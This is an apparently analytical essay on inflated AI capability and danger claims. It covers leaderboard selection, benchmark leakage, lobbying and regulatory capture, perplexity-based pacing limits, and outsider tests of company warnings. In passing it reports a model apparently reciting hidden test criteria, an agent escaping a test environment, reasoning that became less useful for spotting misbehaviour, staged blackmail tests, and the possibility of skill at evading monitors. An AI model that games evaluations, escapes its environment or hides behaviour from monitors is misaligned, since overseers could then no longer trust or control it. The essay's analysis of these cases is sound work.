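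The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent figures for their simulated gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the real bias at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure fits the arithmetic above. The best of 50 scores is about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so an 11-point bias implies noise of about 5 points, which is plausible with more votes per version.

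LMArena added that the bias fades as new visitors vote on the released model. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to label the model's rating "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This would help people who consult the site later, but launch announcements use the early rating. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena had not addressed the point he found most interesting, which was that companies could still submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the ones that did poorly, so the public would never learn their scores.

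If the versions really differ, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model and got 1097 and 1059, and part of that gap may well reflect a real difference between them. But customers benefit only if they receive the version that earned the score, and the researchers found no guarantee of that on Chatbot Arena. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Neither source is disinterested. LeCun was leaving to found a rival company, and several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, a conflict of interest they disclosed.

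The same arithmetic applies to ordinary tests. On a 200-question test, a model that gets half of all questions right will score 50%, give or take 3.5 points. If a company runs the test ten times and reports the best run, it will typically report about 55%. That score overstates the model's ability, since the model will probably score about 50% next time, whereas a model that breaks into a system on its seventh try has still broken in.

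### Test answers in the training data

Scores also rise when test questions leak into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to catch this in base models, which have completed the main stage of training but haven't yet been turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let it continue writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers and even a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions.

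ERNIE had the highest average of the four Chinese models in the study, 85.2 across 20 benchmarks. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so a developer can evidently keep most test questions out of its training data. The adjustment understates ERNIE's ability, because the model could surely have solved some of the leaked problems unaided. Its adjusted HumanEval score, for example, is below 4%, which is not a realistic measure of its programming ability. But the method also counts only near-verbatim copies, so it would miss a question that the model had learned in different wording.

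The evidence about finished models is less direct. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, solved 83.8% of a set of 89 coding tasks but only 68.0% after small changes to their requirements or starting code. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. Kimi's output also included grading rules that nobody had given it. On a task to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, it listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test would check. A trained musician might have guessed those, so the example is weak by itself. But when the researchers prompted Kimi to list its instructions, an automatic grader found apparent cases of this on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the previous version.

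This can happen without anyone cheating, because keeping public tests out of the training data takes active effort, as a speaker noted in a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). The speaker reported that when Claude Opus was given the beginning of a task from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it could recite the rest.

Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores in launch announcements until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, recommended switching to another test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites leaked answers, which raise scores, but it also describes a fault that lowered them. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and reported that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.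 An assessor therefore could not have corrected the scores by lowering them all.

### Demonstrations, forecasts and the Erdős problems

Demonstrations can mislead by leaving out what people did to make them work. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes the model persuading a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites) by pretending to have poor eyesight. Popular writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have retold such stories to large audiences. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the system card omits the testers' prompts and interventions, so a partly guided exercise reads like a plan the model made on its own.

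Forecasts are even harder to check. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei is much gloomier about white-collar jobs than his counterparts at OpenAI and Nvidia. His forecast is a warning to employees that employers may take as a reason to buy AI. It could still be right, but no current test result can settle that, so assessors should keep such forecasts separate from evidence about what current models can do.

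In October 2025, an OpenAI executive turned a modest claim about GPT-5 into a larger one. The mathematician Mark Sellke had written that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems, posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had echoed Weil's post before he deleted it.

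Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it takes much less mathematical skill than proving a new theorem. An assessor who believed Weil would have credited GPT-5 with an ability it had not shown.

OpenAI's later mathematical results held up, so dismissing all its mathematical claims as worthless would have been a bigger mistake. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described on his blog. OpenAI's reputation was a poor guide in both years, but outsiders could check the claims themselves. Bloom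 could refute Weil because the papers were already published, and mathematicians could confirm the later results because they had the proofs. Few other claims about AI are so easy to check without access to the model.

### Exaggeration to investors

Weil's post caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but exaggerating to investors can be illegal. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with promoting AI abilities they could not substantiate. In *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*, Weiner (2026), a securities lawyer, reports that investors have also brought 51 AI-related class actions over five years. Most included allegations of overstated AI, though an allegation does not establish that a company exaggerated.

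None of the companies Weiner names trains general-purpose models. In the early cases, firms were accused of advertising technology that did not exist, which is easier to prove than that a firm chose unrepresentative benchmarks. The results DeepSeek chose to report, for example, would be hard to challenge as false, because CAISI got the same result when it repeated one of the tests. So assessors should not expect securities law to have screened the capability claims they receive.

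### Danger as advertising

Some critics argue that AI companies also advertise their products' dangers, because a product that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in spring 2026 that such warnings were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her view that they also draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf made similar criticisms in the BBC article. If Bender is right, assessors may overestimate the risk of catastrophe and underestimate harms that are already happening.

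In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" after it warned about the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos model and restricted the model to selected organisations. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman sells a competing product, and Anthropic's motive for the warning doesn't establish whether Mythos was as capable as the company said.

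Altman has also warned about AI many times. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. He wrote the 2015 post months before he and others founded OpenAI, when he had no AI model to sell. That suggests his fear came before the marketing, although a sincere belief can later become commercially useful.

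Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls AI companies' warnings about their own technology "doom trolling". *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its trucks may burst into flames and that Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money. His New York Times article, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, suggests that companies that don't believe their warnings may want to make the technology seem powerful before a share listing and to attract engineers from a culture that already expects disaster.

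Newport's dilemma leaves out people who believe that disaster is possible and that quitting would leave the work to someone more reckless. He may be right that this is a poor excuse. But a company can behave badly and still be right about the danger, so an assessor can learn little about the size of the risk from the charge of hypocrisy. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, arguing that companies and commentators exploit the public's taste for apocalypse. But he assumes the warnings are false, so his account of why people make them cannot be evidence that they are false.

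The Ford comparison also exposes a weakness in the theory. A report about burning trucks would not sell trucks. Danger can help sell AI only to people who want the capabilities that make it dangerous, such as security teams looking for the tool that attackers may soon have, or investors betting on the most powerful model. Many other people are put off by it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that AI companies are in "full panic" because the public dislikes AI and politicians of both parties may rush to slow or stop it. Some companies may hope to gain from the resulting rules, but emphasizing danger looks like a poor way to win customers.

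Axios offers another explanation for warnings that sound like hype. Developers' staff use new models weeks before the public does, and see early training data on future models months ahead. Someone who uses a chatbot as a search engine may therefore dismiss a warning about a model they have never seen. This is a good reason not to judge the warnings by the products now on sale. But outsiders must take the claims on trust until the model comes out, and staff who spend all day with a technology they admire can sincerely overrate it.

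Marketing may influence which warnings get a polished report, but it does not explain them all. Developers publicise dangers that make their models look impressive, such as extraordinary hacking skill. They also publish unflattering findings, including OpenAI's admission that its Astra model's written reasoning had become less useful for spotting misbehaviour.

### What the exaggeration does to assessed risk

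Exaggerating a model's ability raises its assessed risk only where the harm depends on that ability. On Chatbot Arena, 20 extra points mean visitors prefer a model's answers in about 53% of votes instead of 50%, which is irrelevant to whether it can help build a weapon. Leaked questions from a school mathematics test hardly matter either. Coding scores matter more, because skill at coding helps with hacking. OpenAI says tracking such skills is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous abilities. A coding score that partly reflects memorised answers could therefore affect a risk assessment as well as a launch announcement.

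Exaggeration can also mislead governments about how long they have to prepare for new AI abilities to become freely available. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, and its chosen benchmarks suggest that freely available models are about two months behind leading American ones, while CAISI's tests suggest eight. A government that relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks would therefore expect an ability that only closed models have today to be openly released six months sooner than CAISI's tests suggest.

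A sales pitch may also omit dangerous abilities. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.2 would have led readers to overestimate the model's programming ability, but Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out, and that it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks.

When an AI system can cause harm by making mistakes, exaggerating its ability leads assessors to underestimate the risk. Suppose a company says that its medical chatbot answers 98% of questions correctly when the true figure is 92%. An assessor who believes the company will expect patients to get 20 wrong answers per thousand instead of 80.

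Developers also have a commercial reason to overstate their safeguards, because a hospital or bank will not want a model that leaks its records or helps criminals. They can do this with the same techniques that inflate capability scores. Newport wants AI companies to behave like normal consumer businesses, which would include saying that they do not intend to cause existential damage. If they followed his advice, assessors would hear more reassurance, whether or not the products had become any safer.

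Choosing the best of many results is especially harmful when the results concern safeguards. Suppose a company builds ten equally good filters, each of which lets through 5% of attacks, and tests each on 500 attacks. Chance alone will make the measured rates vary by about one percentage point. The best of the ten will seem to let through about 3.5%, and if the company publishes that figure, an assessor will expect 35 successful attacks per thousand when the true number is 50.

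## Whether companies stress danger to shape the rules

Warnings of danger may help a company more with lawmakers than with customers. Critics who suspect this make two accusations. One is that companies warn of danger to get rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. The other is that companies talk about distant catastrophe so that lawmakers will overlook the harm AI already does and treat the companies as the only ones competent to control it. A company with the first aim would lobby for strict rules, and one with the second would lobby for weak ones, so it helps to look at what companies have lobbied for.

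### Why a company might want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can help companies in ways they cannot help themselves, such as by keeping out new competitors. The few firms that benefit each gain enough to lobby hard, while millions of customers each lose too little to notice. When rules come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, this is usually called regulatory capture.

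Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. The rivals have to charge more or sell less, so the firm can raise its own prices or take their customers. It does not have to bankrupt them or, as in a price war, sell at a loss first.

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales and 20% for one with $50 million. If the large company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $50 million in new sales to recover its $10 million, the entire revenue of one small rival. If the law puts two such rivals out of business and the large company takes all their customers, it ends up $10 million a year better off.

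If the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the small rivals pay nothing and keep their customers, while the large company loses $10 million. The burden is heaviest, at 2% of revenue, for a developer just above the threshold. The regulatory capture explanation therefore depends heavily on whom a law exempts, which anyone can check by reading it.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why laws that benefit particular businesses often have sincere supporters as well as self-interested ones. When a town bans Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists supply the moral case, and bootleggers profit because the legal shops are closed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. But the fact that a company would profit from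 regulation is not evidence for or against the danger of AI. It matters more to an assessor whether the people who sincerely fear AI have evidence that did not come from the companies.

### The accusations in the critics' own words

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, has made the first accusation for years. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including developers who release their models' weights. He later compared warnings about AI, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, to the fear of nuclear power, which he said oil companies spent years creating.

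The comparison is loose, because oil companies were warning about somebody else's product, while AI companies that call AI dangerous are also talking about their own. It fits better when a company with closed models warns specifically about open weights, which is the case Ng complains about most. Ng himself has an interest in light rules because he invests in AI start-ups. He admits that people's motives are hard to guess and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

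In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the California law his company had backed exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

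AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making, made the second accusation in April 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. He argues that AI executives instead "shift attention towards potential threats". In his account, European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in early 2023, and the AI Act threatened the companies' profits. He argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control their creations. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules in the United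 States.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. But his history has gaps. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, so their failure to stop work is poor evidence of duplicity. He also attributes the May 2023 statement on extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised it and many academics signed it.

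The AI Act does not fit Kayser-Bril's argument well. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept duties for AI used in hiring, credit and similar decisions, and added new ones for the most powerful general-purpose models, so worry about catastrophe coincided with more obligations for large developers. He says von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act a few months after her speech. The Commission's main proposal to soften it came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and was justified by the need to simplify rules and help European firms compete.

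Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the diversion argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is decent evidence against the simplest form of the argument, but weaker evidence about legislatures, where time is short and a hearing on extinction can take the place of a hearing on hiring software.

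### People who fear AI and do not sell it

Many people with no AI products to sell share the companies' fears. In 1951, decades before any AI company could have profited from the idea, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. Yoshua Bengio was a university professor when he signed the statement on extinction.

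In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the long-term effects of advanced AI. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only a minority of those invited took part, some respondents worked for AI companies, and experts in building AI may not be experts in forecasting. Still, it would be hard to attribute concern among so many researchers to the lobbying strategy of a few firms.

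Academics can also gain attention and research money from alarm, as Ng points out. And they depend on developers for facts about the newest models, so their agreement about an unreleased model's hacking skills would be weak evidence. But anyone can examine the arguments behind their agreement that a machine much more capable than people might be hard to control.

### The state laws and who paid to stop them

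California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the main duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to resemble the California law, uses the same revenue threshold. In practice, both laws mainly bind companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A start-up that builds products on another company's model has no duties under either law.

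This is close to the exempted version of the example above, so neither law does much to raise small rivals' costs. Such a law could still favour one large developer over another. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and detailed system cards, so complying cost it less than it would a competitor that published little. The advantage is real but modest, and any company that already follows a good practice gains from a law that requires it.

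Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture at least fits Anthropic's support for state AI bills, but it does not fit the companies that warned about extinction in 2023 and then fought the rules. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while technology trade groups opposed it and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of New York's RAISE Act once that state's governor had agreed to a softer version.

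Political donations support the same conclusion. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections), raised about $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers included Andreessen's venture firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The PAC favours a single, light national framework over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to its own groups for state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

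These sums favour lighter rules by more than nine to one. Some of the money came from investors instead of developers, and the totals stop in early 2026, months before the election. But most of the donors were paying to defeat people who took the danger seriously, not to frighten anyone into regulating AI. This gives an assessor more reason to worry that developers play down the danger.

### The 18-day shutdown

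A company that warns about its own model also risks persuading the government to restrict it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Although the order covered only foreigners, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff.

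The timing suggests that Anthropic's own warnings may have led to the directive, which came two months after the company publicly warned about Mythos's hacking skills. A press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), links the directive to concerns about the models' security capabilities. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures, notes that the directive also followed an executive order of 2 June.

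The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's description, which said that the order cited "national security authorities". That phrase identifies the order's legal basis but not the evidence behind it. Officials may have relied on Anthropic's warnings, their own tests, or something else. Anthropic had made Mythos the best-known example of a dangerous model, so its claims probably contributed, but nobody outside the government can say how much.

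Whatever the cause, the episode does not fit well with the theory that danger claims raise rivals' costs. Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI, could not sell its two best models for more than two weeks, while its competitors could still sell theirs. It still said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had just lost its best products to an unpublished order, so it had an obvious commercial reason to want such a process, as well as a reasonable complaint.

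### Private lobbying

Developers have sometimes lobbied in private for weaker regulation than their public warnings implied. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, and had argued in 2022 that a general-purpose system like GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. Altman's public position had also changed by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

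On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine developers periodically, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

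Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, adds that a court could stop a model for 45 days, and that the draft sets thresholds of $500 million in revenue and 10^25 computing operations. The revenue threshold would spare small firms, as California's does. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so Anthropic's own models would be less likely to fall below it. The company has since said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Anthropic was therefore not exempting itself through the rules on whom the law covers.

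Critics objected that Anthropic's draft bill gave the government too little power over the companies it covered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft from Obernolte and Trahan would also override state laws, suspending them for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced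 AI.

Anthropic said the draft only put into legal language a framework it had promoted openly since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. These included Amodei's ideas for slowing frontier development, which were too new to have become policy language, according to Cimino's reply, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, because a draft bill shows what a company is willing to accept. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised within days to revise the draft.

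The leak hurts Anthropic's reputation, but it also weakens the simplest accusation against the company, that it uses fear to burden rivals with costly rules. If that were its aim, its confidential draft was the place to ask for such rules. Anthropic instead asked for narrow government powers, evaluators that developers could pay, and relief from some state laws. That looks more like the second accusation, that a company gains influence over regulation by talking about danger and then helps to write mild rules for itself. But the rules in the draft were about catastrophe, so Anthropic was not using catastrophe as a distraction. The campaigners who wanted regulation on moral grounds, whom Yandle would call the "Baptists", read the bill from the company that stood to gain, his "bootlegger", and campaigned against it.

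The trigger in the draft would also affect what developers later tell assessors. If the government could block a model only when it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk, a developer would have a strong reason to describe the risk from its own new model as remote, even while warning publicly about the dangers of AI in general. An assessor could therefore hear the same company exaggerate future dangers and understate present ones.

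### Limits on capability, and whom they would slow

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a much stricter measure than a reporting rule. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and conceded that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

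Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of how surprised it is by the right answers:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that developers promise not to go below.

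Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and feedback to solve problems and act as assistants. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers behind the objection:

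| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

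A perplexity limit would favour developers that are good at reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has been one of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5. But pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and an unreleased OpenAI model has a lower loss still. A limit near today's level would therefore cut off an approach that is currently working very well for OpenAI, which weakens the suspicion of self-interest.

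A limit on pretraining would also constrain Anthropic, so Kaplan's objection to it could be self-serving. Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the last has a much lower loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But Anthropic also has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), so it would be well placed to exploit the loophole Kaplan warns about. He fears that developers under a pretraining limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that misbehave. Anthropic says that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

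Kaplan would add measures of a model's general ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. He also links these measures to Amodei's proposal that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research.

Each measure would slow somebody different:

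| Measure | Who would hit the limit first | Who would have an easier time |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Developers with the best pretraining | Developers that rely on reinforcement learning, and those still catching up |
| General ability after training | Developers with the strongest finished models | Developers whose models excel at things the index leaves out |
| Skill at evading monitors | Developers with weak monitoring | Developers that have already invested in monitoring |
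| AI's share of AI research, or a waiting period | Developers that have automated the most research | Developers that still depend mainly on people |

Anthropic has an advantage under its own proposals because it has already built some of the measurement systems. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of its research that AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A competitor would have to build comparable systems from scratch. Salop and Scheffman described this effect, but here it would fall on other very large companies. But a waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the best internal model, which in some months would be Anthropic.

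None of this would burden a small start-up, which has no frontier model to limit. Small firms and slower rivals might even benefit. If the leader has a loss of 0.80 and a follower 0.85, a floor of 0.80 stops the leader and lets the follower catch up. It also guarantees that the follower cannot overtake, at least in pretraining, which is worth a good deal to a leader that already has most of the customers. (These losses are invented. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the published figures of OpenAI and Anthropic can't be ranked against each other.)

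Who would gain therefore depends on where the limit sits, and OpenAI has not said. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal also names no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Both companies can point to delays they have already accepted. OpenAI says an agent's escape from a test environment in September led it to pause training and testing of its strongest models, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. These delays are more persuasive than a proposal with no stated limit, although only the companies know how much they lost by delaying.

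People who study AI forecasts and don't sell AI models also see some merit in OpenAI's idea. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded that limiting perplexity would be useful if a reasonable third party enforced the limit, though less useful than other ways of slowing development. They worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance suddenly when the limit loosened or somebody broke it.

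They also show how easily a developer could cheat. A model could be capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave any text containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch a trick that crude but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan similarly warns that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost no ability. Developers now gain prestige from a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to report a high one. An assessor comparing figures from before and after the limit could then conclude that progress had slowed when only the measurements had changed.

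## What happened when outsiders tested companies' danger claims

Outsiders can sometimes test whether a company's warning is accurate, whatever the motive behind it. Four cases are well known: OpenAI's fear in 2019 that people would misuse its GPT-2 model, Anthropic's announcement in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, companies' statements that they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological weapons, and staged tests in which models blackmailed people.

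Companies' warnings about their models often combine three claims: that a model has a dangerous ability of a certain size, that no other model has it, and that serious harm will follow if anyone can use it. A company can be right about the size of an ability and wrong about the harm, so each claim needs its own check.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs of English, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

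Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of a version half its size that was already public. Two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, after spending about $50,000 on computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

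OpenAI was roughly right that people would find GPT-2's text convincing, but it overestimated the immediate harm. Nine months without known misuse could not have ruled out later misuse, and propagandists did eventually use language models, though much more capable ones.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that, when a user told it to, the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and build exploits (working attacks) that used them. Outsiders later reached different verdicts on the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to build exploits.

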